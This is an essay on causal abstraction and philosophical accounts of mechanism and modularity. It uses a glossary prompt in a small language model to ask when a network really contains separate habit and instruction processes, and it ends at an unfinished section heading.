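# Causal Abstraction and the Individuation of Processes Within One Neural Network

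## What it means to say that one network contains two processes

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small causal model, such as a short algorithm, correctly describes a much larger system. Its main users include researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside neural networks. They can read and change every number in a network, but people can learn very little from the numbers alone. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories, explanations that sound right but have no connection to a network's internal workings.

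When a language model receives an instruction that conflicts with a familiar pattern in its training text and gives the familiar answer anyway, people say that a habit beat the instruction. Taken literally, this means that the network contains two processes and that one prevailed over the other. That may be true, or the network may perform a single computation with an unwelcome result, which people merely describe as two competing processes.

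*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) gives a clean example from an experiment on how familiar word meanings interfere with temporary ones. In the prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest". The prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "Using only this glossary, a word related to 'doctor' is". The instructed answer is "forest". The habitual answer, "hospital", competes with it because of a trained association, which is a model's tendency, acquired in training, to continue a text in a familiar way. If "hospital" prevailed over "forest", the case would be an instruction override.

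### From the prompt to the margin

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33.

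Most large language models have an architecture called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. The values that the network computes are its activations. Each layer adds its output to a running total at each token's position, called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, which is how anything about the glossary entry can reach the end of the prompt. Feedforward networks add an output computed at each position using only the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each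 result by the sum of all the results.

The margin is the score of the instructed answer minus the score of the habitual answer. Wang computes it as log P(forest) − log P(hospital). When each answer is a single token, this equals the difference between the two logits, because softmax's normalizing term is the same for both and cancels out.

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, the margin on the doctor prompt is +8.03, so "forest" is about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" and no override occurs. When Wang replaces "doctor" with the neutral word "class" in both places, the margin rises to +16.78, a ratio of about 19 million. The familiar word roughly halves the instructed answer's lead on the logarithmic scale. The lead could have shrunk because "hospital" gained or because "forest" lost, so Wang recommends examining the two logits separately.

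### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from other variables. Three variables are enough for a toy account of the doctor prompt:

- G, the support for "forest" that comes from the glossary. Its value is 17 if the prompt contains the entry and 0 if it does not.
- H, the support for "hospital" that comes from habit. Its value is 9 if the queried word is "doctor" and 0 if it is "class".
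- M, the margin, with the rule M = G − H.

The toy model gives a margin of 8 for "doctor" and 17 for "class". These margins are close to Gemma's figures only because 17 and 9 are those figures rounded.

An intervention sets a variable or replaces its rule from outside, while leaving the other rules unchanged. If an experimenter sets H to 0, M rises to 17 and G does not change. If the experimenter sets M to 0, neither G nor H changes, because influence in this model runs only towards M. Geiger and colleagues call fixing a variable at one value a hard intervention, and replacing its rule a soft intervention. For example, a soft intervention could halve H, so that "doctor" contributes 4.5 and "class" still contributes nothing.

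The philosophical position behind these definitions is interventionism. Millière and Buckner (2024) say in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) extends the idea to computation, where an explanation has to answer "what-if-things-were-different" questions about the system.

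A neural network is already a causal model in this sense. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the activations of each layer as a variable and the layer's arithmetic as the rule. Setting a neuron to zero is then a hard intervention, and so is patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. People disagree about whether anything in the network corresponds to G and H, but not about its causal structure at this level of detail.

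A component of a mechanism is a part whose behaviour follows its own stable rule. A process is one or more components that together turn an input into a definite contribution to the output. In the toy model, the path from the glossary entry through G to the margin is one process, and the path from the queried word through H is another.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who remarks that habit and instruction are both at work in the doctor prompt could mean any of the following:

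- Shared probability: "forest" and "hospital" both have some probability.
- Opposed contributions: some internal parts raise "forest" and other parts raise "hospital".
- Separate processes: the network contains two processes, and an engineer could alter either one without altering the other.

*On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out that softmax never gives any word a probability of zero, because the exponential function never reaches zero. "Hospital" would therefore keep some probability even in a model that had never been trained on the word "doctor". An n-gram model, a much simpler predictor that only counts how often words follow one another, also gives some probability to every continuation it has counted.

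Shared probability also does not imply separate processes. Suppose a weather forecaster uses one rule to turn air pressure into a single score *s* and reports the chance of rain as 1/(1 + e^−s). Rain and dry weather both get some probability at every pressure, but any change to the rule that raises the chance of rain lowers the chance of dry weather by the same amount. There is no rain process that an engineer could adjust separately from a dry-weather process. Every uncertain predictor divides probability among outcomes, so the probability of "hospital" is not by itself evidence of a second process.

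Opposed contributions are harder to establish. The final vector in the residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added, and the logits are linear in that vector if the final rescaling step is held fixed. The margin therefore splits into a sum with one term for each layer or head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure, which is usually called direct logit attribution. An analyst might find terms of +6, +5, −2 and −1, adding up to 8, and conclude that two parts of the network promote "forest" and two promote "hospital".

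The arithmetic is correct, but it gives little support to the conclusion. A sum over hundreds of attention heads will nearly always include both positive and negative terms. The terms also depend on how the analyst divides the network. For example, a head that contributes +3 can be split into two pieces contributing +5 and −2 by dividing its output vector along suitable axes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that even the obvious units, neurons and attention heads, often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, so a head is not necessarily a component, let alone a process.

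A single head can also raise some logits and lower others. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that fills in Sudoku-style number grids. When a digit is already in a column, one specialised head lowers that digit's logit throughout the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. It is far more natural to see these effects as one operation, which registers that the column already has the digit, than as two, although a list of contributions would show them separately. Disabling the head would remove both effects.

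The reverse inference also fails, because two processes can be separate without conflicting. If the glossary had defined "doctor" as "hospital", a glossary process and a habit process could both exist and make the same answer more likely.

### What "literal" means

The toy model with G and H runs one computation from prompt to output, yet it contains two processes by construction. A sceptic might still argue that talk of two processes in a network must be figurative, because the network runs a single computation and all it does is predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this move the Re-description Fallacy. Describing a model's work as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication does not answer questions about its causal mechanisms.

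A better criterion is whether the two-process description makes correct predictions about interventions that a one-process description gets wrong. If it does, the description is literal. If it fits the outputs but makes no such predictions, the analyst has imposed it, though it may still be a useful summary of behaviour.

The criterion refers to interventions because systems that behave identically can have different internal mechanisms. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a system matches a thinking system's behaviour by looking up every conversational reply in a table, and shares none of its internal mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case in 30 small recurrent networks, which work through a sequence one step at a time. All 30 had learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a string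 of binary digits had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. The team then patched groups of internal units and looked for the smallest group that carried the answer over from another input more than 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A count of units is not a count of processes, but if perfect accuracy does not determine how many units are needed to carry the answer, it is unlikely to determine how many processes a network contains.

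The same paper gives a more extreme example, in which the outputs of a recurrent network and a one-way chain agree exactly at a chosen delay. Trials that use only input and output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The doctor prompt allows a similar comparison on paper. One network is the toy model, in which G and H feed into M. The second has a single internal variable S, which a table sets for each of the four combinations of entry and word, and M equals S. The two networks give the same margin on every prompt. An experimenter runs each network on the prompt with the glossary entry and the word "class", then copies an internal value from that run into the runs on the other three prompts. The copied value is H in the two-process network and S in the one-process network.

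| Prompt | Margin before patching, either network | Margin after patching H | Margin after patching S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary entry, "doctor" | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Glossary entry, "class" | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| No entry, "doctor" | −9 | 0 | 17 |
| No entry, "class" | 0 | 0 | 17 |

An analyst who believes there are two processes predicts that the patch will remove the habit and leave the glossary's contribution unchanged, at 17 where there is an entry and 0 where there is none. This prediction is right for the network with G and H but wrong for the network with S. "Two processes" is therefore a literal description of the first network and an interpretation imposed on the second, although their unpatched outputs never differ. The doctor prompt in the top row does not distinguish the networks, because the patch restores the full margin in both.

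The conclusion about the second network assumes that the experimenter replaces S as a whole. S has a different value in each of the four situations, so a suitable code could extract one variable for the entry and another for the word. Someone who edited S through that code would reproduce the two-process pattern exactly. Whether such an edit should count is a hard question, and much of the argument over causal abstraction depends on the answer.

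Many real experiments give results like the top row of the table. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can establish that a part matters to an output without settling what the part does. They advise researchers to state the operation they think the part performs and derive from it which quantities should change and which should stay the same. This is harder in large networks than in the toy case because later layers sometimes compensate for a disabled attention head, by amounts that vary from input to input. If the margin barely changes, the head may have done nothing, or something else may have taken over its work.

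## Independent changeability as the mark of distinct components

If an engineer could remove a model's tendency to answer "hospital" without changing its response to the glossary, most people would accept that the tendency and the response are two things. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, builds a general account of mechanisms on this idea, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose behaviour someone could, in principle, change one at a time. He begins with interventions because the account depends on what counts as changing only one part.

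### Interventions and invariance

An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change in X that affects Y, if at all, only through X, and that is not correlated with other causes of Y. In Woodward's example, air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings the storm, so lowering the needle by lowering the air pressure is not an intervention on the needle with respect to the storm. If someone instead intervenes by setting the needle with a random number generator, the correlation between needle and storm disappears, which shows that the needle does not cause the storm.

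A generalization relating X to Y is invariant if it holds under some interventions on X, though not necessarily all. For example, the force exerted by a spring grows in proportion to its extension until the spring is stretched too far, and within that range people can use the rule to control the force. Woodward prefers invariance to the older idea that mechanisms follow laws of nature, because the rules for springs and gears have exceptions and hold only for objects of a particular make. Invariance also suits trained networks, because a rule that describes one attention head in one model on ordinary English text can be invariant even though it is nothing like a law of nature.

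### Two forces on one block

Woodward calls his condition MECH. It is a necessary condition, so a model that meets it may still be wrong. An acceptable model of a mechanism must:

1. describe an organized set of parts;
2. give each part a generalization that is invariant under interventions;
3. give the parts generalizations that are independently changeable; and
4. show how the overall output would vary if someone manipulated the input to a part or changed the part itself.

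His first illustration is a block sliding down an inclined plane. Gravity pulls a block of mass *m* down a slope of angle θ with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction opposes the motion with a force of μ*N*. Here μ is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the two surfaces, and *N* is the force with which block and slope press against each other, equal to *mg* cos θ. The net force is therefore

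*mg* sin θ − μ*mg* cos θ,

and dividing by *m* gives the acceleration, *g* sin θ − μ*g* cos θ.

The block has only one acceleration, and nobody could tell by watching it how much of the net force came from gravity and how much from friction. There are nevertheless two components, because greasing the slope lowers μ and leaves the rule for gravity alone. Moving the apparatus to a weaker gravitational field changes the gravity rule and leaves the friction rule alone. With a 1 kg block, a 30-degree slope and a μ of 0.3 that grease reduces to 0.1, the forces in newtons are:

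| Condition | Gravity along the slope | Friction | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry slope | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Greased slope | 4.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Dry slope on the Moon | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the amount of friction on the Moon falls along with gravity because the block presses less hard on the slope. The friction rule has not changed, since friction is still 0.3 times *N*. Independent changeability concerns the rules, and a change to one component may well alter another's input and therefore its output. Woodward adds that an engineer could attach a second weight to the block by a rope and pulley, which would add a third force without changing the rules for the first two.

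The toy account of the doctor prompt has the same form, with a margin of G − H in place of a net force. The rival network, in which a table sets a single variable S, does not have this form. To remove the habit from that network, the engineer would have to change both "doctor" entries in the table, replacing 8 with 17 and −9 with 0. These edits are independent, and making only one would leave a habit that operates only when the glossary is present, or only when it is absent. No part of that network follows the rule "subtract 9 for 'doctor'", so the two-process model fails the second clause of MECH, and the third need not be considered.

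### A genetic switch, and some doubtful boxes

Woodward's biological example is the lac operon, the genetic switch that controls whether the bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose. In François Jacob and Jacques Monod's model, three structural genes code for the enzymes. A separate regulatory gene makes a repressor protein, which binds to a stretch of DNA called the operator and stops the cell from reading the structural genes. When lactose is present, its product allolactose binds to the repressor and disables it, and the cell starts making the enzymes.

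The model predicts what happens when biologists change one gene at a time. Cells with a mutant regulatory gene that makes no repressor should produce the enzymes at full levels whether or not lactose is present, and they do. If the structural gene for the enzyme beta-galactosidase is also defective, the cells make none of that enzyme. When biologists then introduce a piece of chromosome with working copies of both genes, the cells make the enzyme for a while and stop, presumably because enough repressor has built up. If lactose instead switched the structural genes on directly, cells without a repressor should not make the enzymes when lactose is absent.

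Allolactose causes enzyme production by disabling something that would have prevented it, without passing any energy to production. Woodward uses this case against theories on which causation requires the transfer of some physical quantity. An instruction-following process in a network could likewise work entirely by disabling a part that suppresses the instructed answer, so anyone who looks for the process only among the parts that promote that answer could miss it.

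Woodward is much less confident about psychology. Psychologists often accept that distinct parts must be "separately modifiable", a criterion he takes from Saul Sternberg's work on mental processing stages. But they rarely give convincing evidence that the boxes in their box-and-arrow diagrams meet it, and he considers this a reason to doubt that the diagrams describe genuine mechanisms. A diagram with one box for "habit", another for "instruction" and arrows from both to "answer" deserves the same doubt until someone has changed the contents of one box and checked whether the other changed too.

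### Machines that resist separate changes

Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many causal systems are not modular. Her main example is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit when the bread is done. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it must move with the lever while the toaster is intact. The lever still causes the rack to move, even though no other cause acts on the rack alone.

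Cartwright adds that a universal requirement of modularity seems to rule out a bomb that nobody can defuse. It would also rule out a device that needs a vacuum to work and has been sealed so that nobody can reach one step without disturbing them all. Someone who requires modularity of every causal system has to say either that such devices are impossible or that their steps do not cause one another, and neither claim is attractive. The philosopher Arthur Fine suggested to Cartwright that defenders of modularity have mistaken a condition that makes causal claims easy to test for one that makes them true. Cartwright herself attributes their view to wishful thinking, since causal systems would be easier to study if all of them were modular. She argues that modularity is dispensable even as a help with testing. For example, taking a medicine makes patients feel cared for, which may speed their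 recovery whatever the drug does. Researchers deal with this by giving the control group a dummy treatment that has the same effect and comparing the groups, rather than by looking for a way to give the drug without the effect.

Cartwright distinguishes two senses of "modular". A system might be modular because each effect has a cause all its own, or because a similar system could exist with one law replaced and the rest intact. She attacks only the first, and says of the second just that she sees no reason to assume that the right alternative systems are always possible. MECH uses the second. If someone unbolts the rack, the lever will still break the circuit, so the toaster satisfies MECH even though the intact machine has no separate cause for the rack. The sealed device is harder to accommodate, and Woodward has to rely on his qualification that the changes need only be possible in principle.

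Daniel Hausman, who has defended modularity with Woodward, replies to cases like the toaster that the lever is only part of the cause. A complete cause also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and two effects are unlikely to share all of these. Cartwright answers that his reply requires disturbances to add to or subtract from an effect, but they usually break the causal connection. She adds that the bolts are part of the design that makes the machine what it is. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) concede that her criticisms exposed gaps in one of their earlier arguments, which they reconstruct. It concerned the related principle that, given its direct causes, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its effects.

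Peter Menzies made modularity part of his account of mechanisms in 2012. He calls a set of equations modular if someone can intervene on the left-hand variable of any one equation without making the others false, and he treats a mechanism as a series of such equations leading from input to output. In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright grants that a fair test needs something like modularity, because if the other rules change while an experimenter varies a cause, the result may be due to that change. But she thinks it is far too strong to require that a suitable intervention always be possible.

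Kuorikoski (2008), in *Varieties of Modularity for Causal and Constitutive Explanations*, gives what is probably the most useful reply. A model represents a particular causal structure within a system, never the whole system. Different models of the same system can differ in how modular they are, which determines what each can explain. The toaster is therefore not a general objection, since a model that treats the lever and rack as a single part is modular, while a finer model may not be.

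The dispute about what is possible in principle matters less for neural networks than for sealed devices, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can change any one of them without changing the others. Cartwright's lesson about testing still applies, since an edit that disturbs two components at once can be informative if the experimenter can measure the unwanted part of the effect and subtract it.

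### Modularity by degrees

In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward (2013) moves to treating modularity as a matter of degree. It belongs to representations of a system and is relative to a class of changes. A description of the brain in terms of "cognitive judgement" and "emotion" might be highly non-modular, while one in terms of neurons is much more modular. A rule might also hold under small changes elsewhere in the system but fail under large ones.

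At the finest grain, networks are trivially modular, because each neuron has its own incoming weights. A list of neurons therefore easily satisfies MECH's third clause, but it doesn't describe habits or instructions. It is harder to determine whether a coarse description, with one component for the glossary and one for the habit, is also modular.

According to Woodward, modularity also does not require everything downstream of an altered part to keep the same output, as the lunar block showed. The effects of different causes do not have to add up either. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, but soaking the match does not change the rule by which a lit match starts a fire. Two components of a network could interact just as strongly and still be distinct.

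Modularity fails when changing one part changes the rules that other parts follow. Woodward's example, which comes from Ralph Greenspan, is a hypothetical gene network in which knocking out one gene reorganizes the links among the rest. In a back-up system, by contrast, a second gene takes over when the first stops working, but it may be following the same rule as always, roughly "act when the first is inactive". A biologist can confirm this by knocking out the first gene and then varying the second. Later attention heads that compensate for a disabled one probably resemble the back-up gene, since their weights are unchanged. Retraining a model to drop a habit is closer to Greenspan's case. Training can adjust weights throughout the network, so a later change in how the model treats glossaries would be weak evidence of how the original was organized.

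If modularity comes in degrees, so does the accuracy of describing a network as two processes. Suppose an edit halves the habit's contribution in the toy account, from 9 to 4.5, and the glossary's contribution falls from 17 to 16.8. The two-process description is slightly wrong, but an engineer could still rely on it. If the glossary's contribution instead falls to 10, the description is a poor guide to any further edit. Somewhere between these cases, whether the network contains one process or two may have no definite answer, but the experimenter can still measure how much an edit to one contribution changes the other. A careful claim would specify the description, the kind of edit and the size of that change.

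### Which parts belong to a process

MECH can be used to tell whether parts are distinct, but not which of them produce the behavior someone wants to explain. For example, an audio amplifier contains transistors that boost the signal and heat sinks that carry off heat. Each can be changed separately, but the heat sinks do not amplify anything.

In 2007, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed the criterion of mutual manipulability. A part's activity belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does and changing what the whole does changes the part. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate it with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The leaves fold because certain cells release potassium ions, which lowers their internal pressure and makes their tissue collapse. Blocking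 the potassium channels is a candidate bottom-up experiment, and touching the plant is a candidate top-down one. For the doctor prompt, the bottom-up experiment would be to overwrite a neuron's activation and measure the margin, and the top-down experiment would be to delete the glossary entry and measure the neuron's activation.

Felipe Romero, and then Baumgartner and Gebharter, pointed out a logical problem with the top-down half. An intervention on the whole with respect to a part would have to affect the part only by way of the whole. But the leaves cannot fold without some change in their cells, and this change is simultaneous with the folding, so it is not an effect of the folding. Whatever makes the whole plant move must therefore also affect its cells by a path that does not go through the movement. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it affects more than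 its target. Taken strictly, Craver's criterion then implies either that nothing is part of a mechanism or that being a part is a kind of causing. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, notes that the objection does not apply to bottom-up experiments.

Several repairs are available. In 2015 Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention so that intervening on a whole may also change whatever the whole depends on. In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel object that this makes the test for parts circular, since the experimenter would already have to know which parts the whole depends on. They propose "horizontally surgical" interventions, which may change the whole and a part at the same time but may directly change at most one thing at each lower level. The whole cannot change unless some constituent at each lower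 level changes with it, so if the intervention directly changed only one thing at a given level, that thing must be the constituent.

The amplifier illustrates what this test excludes. Switching on the voltage produces amplification and warms the heat sink, but the sink warms up only because a transistor warmed up first. Smashing a transistor and a disconnected heat sink with one hammer blow would also stop the amplification, but it fails the test because the blow hits two parts at the same level.

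Kistler replies that real mechanisms rarely permit such interventions. When something touches the head of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the worm backs up. The signal travels through a chain of neurons, and an intervention on the whole response can act directly only on the first link. Several sensory neurons also respond in parallel, and inside each of them many ion channels change shape at once. A transformer is similar, since its layers form a chain and the heads within a layer work in parallel. But unlike worm biologists, experimenters can use software to overwrite a single activation in any layer without changing anything else in that layer. Kistler's objections therefore apply mainly to experiments that change the prompt. Redundancy remains a problem even when only one activation is overwritten. If ten neurons carry the same signal, changing one of them may not change the process's output,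 in which case the experimenter will miss all ten.

Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, keeps Craver's criterion but divides the whole into phases, each with its own variable. An earlier phase can then cause a later change in a part without any conflict between levels. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, replace the criterion. As Kistler explains their view, a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. They ask for matched experiments in which blocking the part while supplying the input disturbs the output, stimulating the part produces the output, and supplying the input alone activates the part. The induced activity must also be of the same kind as the natural activity and fall within the same range. This last requirement is sensible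 for neural networks because it is easy to force a neuron to a value that no prompt would give it.

Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reject the proponents' claim that the replacement preserves the spirit of the original without its confusions. Kistler objects that the replacement suits a simple chain at a single level but cannot handle parts that themselves have parts. He proposes that researchers first build a purely causal model for each candidate part, then merge these models using what they know about where and when each activity occurs. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, concludes that if components are simply causal intermediaries, no special kind of explanation runs between levels, although finding the intermediaries is still worthwhile.

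We can study a language model without settling much of this metaphysics. Causal betweenness is easy to apply there, but it admits too many components. In the upper layers, the vector at the end of the doctor prompt contains information from both the glossary entry and the queried word, so many neurons at that position may lie causally between each of these sources and the answer. The criterion would then assign those neurons to both processes.

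### When two processes use the same parts

Two processes can share parts and still be distinct. Gravity and friction act on the same block and both depend on its mass, but they follow separate rules. Woodward (2013) holds that spatial separation suggests modularity but does not guarantee it, though modularity is less likely where parts are not separate. In neural networks, spatial separation is an even weaker clue because of their arithmetic, as a small example shows.

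Let two neurons, *a* and *b*, each respond to both the glossary support G and the habit support H:

*a* = G + H and *b* = G + 2H.

If the output stage computes 3*a* − 2*b*, it produces the margin, G − H. With G at 17 and H at 9, *a* is 26, *b* is 35 and the margin is 8. An experimenter who sets *a* to zero gets a margin of −70 and may conclude that the two processes cannot be separated, or that there is only one. But an engineer who changes the output weights from 3 and −2 to 2.5 and −1.5 gets 12.5, which is 17 − 4.5. On every prompt, this edit halves the habit's contribution and leaves the glossary's unchanged. Changing only the first weight, from 3 to 2, would eliminate the glossary's contribution and double the habit's.

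The two processes share both neurons and both output weights. The components that can change independently are patterns across the two neurons. This illustrates Woodward's point about representations, since a description in terms of patterns is modular here, while one that assigns a functional role to each neuron is not. Two processes can therefore be distinct even if they share every neuron they use, as long as each includes a component, possibly a pattern, whose rule an engineer could change without altering the other's contribution. Finding that an attention head serves both memory and context would not show that they are a single process.

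Shared weights can pose a more serious problem. Imagine a network with one routine for finding the word that goes with another, which it applies both to glossary entries and to associations from training. Suppose we can adjust only the routine's strength. Doubling it raises the glossary's contribution from 17 to 34 and the training association's from 9 to 18, and no setting changes one without the other. Deleting the glossary entry would still remove its contribution, but only by removing an input, without changing the routine. On Woodward's criterion, this network has one component that receives two inputs, much like the forecaster whose single score gives the chances of both rain and dry weather.

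Real transformers complicate the verdict because they apply the same weights at every position in the text. If the routine runs at one position for the glossary and at another for the habit, editing its weights changes both runs, while overwriting activations at one position changes only one of them. The runs therefore count as separate under changes to activations but not under changes to weights. Which kind of change matters depends on the claim being made. The claim that developers could train the habit away and leave glossaries alone is about weights, but an explanation of how the model arrived at a particular answer can appeal to separate runs, even if the same weights produced both.

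In the two-neuron example, the right patterns followed algebraically from weights known in advance. In a large model, the analyst has to search for the patterns, and a search can succeed too easily, as the code that splits S into two variables showed.

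## Selective influence and dissociation as evidence of separate processes

Psychologists were counting mental processes long before anyone could search for them inside the brain. In 1868, Donders divided reaction times into stages of mental processing, and many later researchers have similarly varied what people see or do and recorded how their performance changes. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) sets out what such experiments can establish.

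Two parts of a process, A and B, are modules in Sternberg's sense if they are separately modifiable, so that each can change without the other changing. This is essentially Woodward's independent changeability. A psychologist cannot alter A directly, but can vary factors such as the clarity of a picture or the size of a reward. The evidence therefore has to come from selective influence, in which one factor changes A but not B and another changes B but not A.

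Sternberg requires four findings to show that processes A and B are separate. Factor F must change the measure of A but not the measure of B, and factor G must change the measure of B but not the measure of A. With F alone, the measure of B might just be insensitive, which G's effect on it rules out. G must also leave the measure of A unchanged, because otherwise B might never change unless A does. G's effect on B shows that this lack of change in A is not due to G being too weak to affect anything.

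### Pure measures: a rat's clock

A pure measure reflects only one part of a process. Sternberg's simplest example is a 1981 experiment by Seth Roberts with ten rats that had learned to press a lever for food. A light or sound began each trial. On some trials, the first press after a fixed time, such as 20 seconds, delivered food. On the others, no food came and the signal stayed on for minutes. On these trials, the rats pressed faster and faster until about the time food would have been due, then slowed down.

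Roberts took two measures from this curve, the time of the peak and the pressing rate at the peak. He then varied when the food became available and how often it came at all.

| Change | Effect on peak time | Effect on peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Food due at 40 seconds instead of 20 | +20 ± 1 seconds | −1.3 ± 2.5 presses per minute |
| Food on 80% of trials instead of 20% | +1.1 ± 1.0 seconds | +42 ± 5 presses per minute |

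All four findings are present, and they support the view that the rat has a clock, which peak time measures, and a separate process that controls how fast it presses. The second process uses information from the clock, but the two are separately modifiable. Other manipulations fit the same division. Interrupting the signal early in a trial shifted only the peak time, and feeding experienced rats before the session changed only the peak rate.

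The small numbers in the table matter as much as the large ones. A noisy experiment can easily miss an effect, so Sternberg asks researchers to report how large an effect they could have missed. Here, the timing of the food probably changed the peak rate by no more than about six presses a minute, which is small compared with 42.

### Composite measures: lost sleep and the margin

Often the experimenter has only one number for the whole process. Such a number is a composite measure if several parts contribute to it, and interpreting it takes an extra assumption, a combination rule that specifies how the contributions combine. If they add, the measure is

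*M* = *u*(F) + *v*(G),

where *u* is A's contribution and *v* is B's. Changing F from one level to another then changes *M* by *u*(F₂) − *u*(F₁), whatever the level of G. The effects of the two factors should therefore be additive, and to check this the experimenter has to test every level of F with every level of G. If the contributions multiply, each factor should instead change *M* by a constant ratio. Because experimenters work with averages, the multiplicative rule also requires the two contributions to be uncorrelated.

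If each stage of processing finishes before the next begins, reaction time is a composite measure that sums the durations of the stages. Andries Sanders and colleagues used this in 1982 to find out which stages a sleepless night slows down. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as dot patterns, either clean or degraded with extra dots. They either named the digit aloud or followed an unfamiliar rule, saying "three" for 2, "four" for 3, "five" for 4 and "two" for 5. They did all of this both after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake in the laboratory.

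The effects of degraded patterns and unfamiliar responses were additive, which suggests that people identify the digit and choose the response in separate stages. Sleep loss added 17 milliseconds to response times when the pattern was clean and 98 when it was degraded. The unfamiliar response rule, however, added practically the same amount of time whether or not people had slept. An additive model of sleep and response rule fitted the average times to within about a millisecond. Sternberg concludes that sleep loss slowed identification but did not affect response selection.

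The margin is also a composite measure, since anything that raises "forest" or lowers "hospital" increases it. In the toy account of the doctor prompt, the combination rule is M = G − H, so the effects of the glossary entry and the queried word are additive, but only on this scale. If an experimenter instead records the probability of "forest", counting only the two answers, "doctor" lowers that probability by 0.0003 when the entry is present and by 0.4999 when it is absent. The same network now shows a large interaction, so anyone claiming additivity has to specify the scale.

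Even perfect additivity does not establish two processes, because the rival network with the single variable S gives exactly the same margins. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's later work, makes the general point that a single module that responds to a weighted sum of two factors will produce additive effects and, if its response is nonlinear, can produce almost any interaction. The comment concedes that Sternberg never claimed otherwise, since he treats additivity as support for a joint hypothesis about the parts and the rule, but readers may take additivity as proof.

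It proposes a second measure as the remedy. Suppose there is only one module, and each measure either always rises or always falls as the module's output rises. If both measures go up between the first condition and the second, they must also move in the same direction between the second and the third. If one then rises while the other falls, a single module cannot explain the results. Selective effects on two measures, like those in Roberts's experiment, are also strong evidence against a single module, provided that the measures that appear unaffected really are unaffected.

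For the doctor prompt, the obvious two measures are the "forest" logit and the "hospital" logit. Each should be taken relative to a neutral word's logit, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Neither measure is guaranteed to be pure, since a glossary process might work partly by suppressing "hospital" and so affect both.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage, have more often compared tasks. In a double dissociation, one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another can do task 2 but not task 1. Neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred that the tasks depend on separate modules and that each patient has lost a different one. A single patient is not enough for this inference, because one task may demand more of the same system. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin,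 Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that allows normal walking but not running, although both use the knee.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a well-known pair of patients. PW could read 67% of concrete words, such as "tree", but only 13% of abstract ones. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Differences in severity can produce a weaker version of this pattern within one system. If slight damage mostly impairs task 1 and severe damage mostly impairs task 2, two patients with different amounts of the same damage will have opposite strengths. But the more severely damaged patient will do worse on both tasks. PW and CAV each outperformed the other on one kind of word, so a difference in severity does not explain their results.

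A largely shared system can also produce a double dissociation in other ways. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can digest what the other cannot, yet both foods go through the same digestive system. Back-up strategies can have a similar effect. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks, and the dissociation arises only because each task has a different substitute.

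Sternberg also objects that comparing two tasks means comparing two complex processes, which reveals little about the parts of either unless the researcher already has a theory of both. In his own method, the task stays the same, and the factors change how well its parts work without adding, removing or replacing any. In *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011), he blamed the comparison of tasks for a mistaken conclusion about sleep deprivation.

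### Networks with no module for either task

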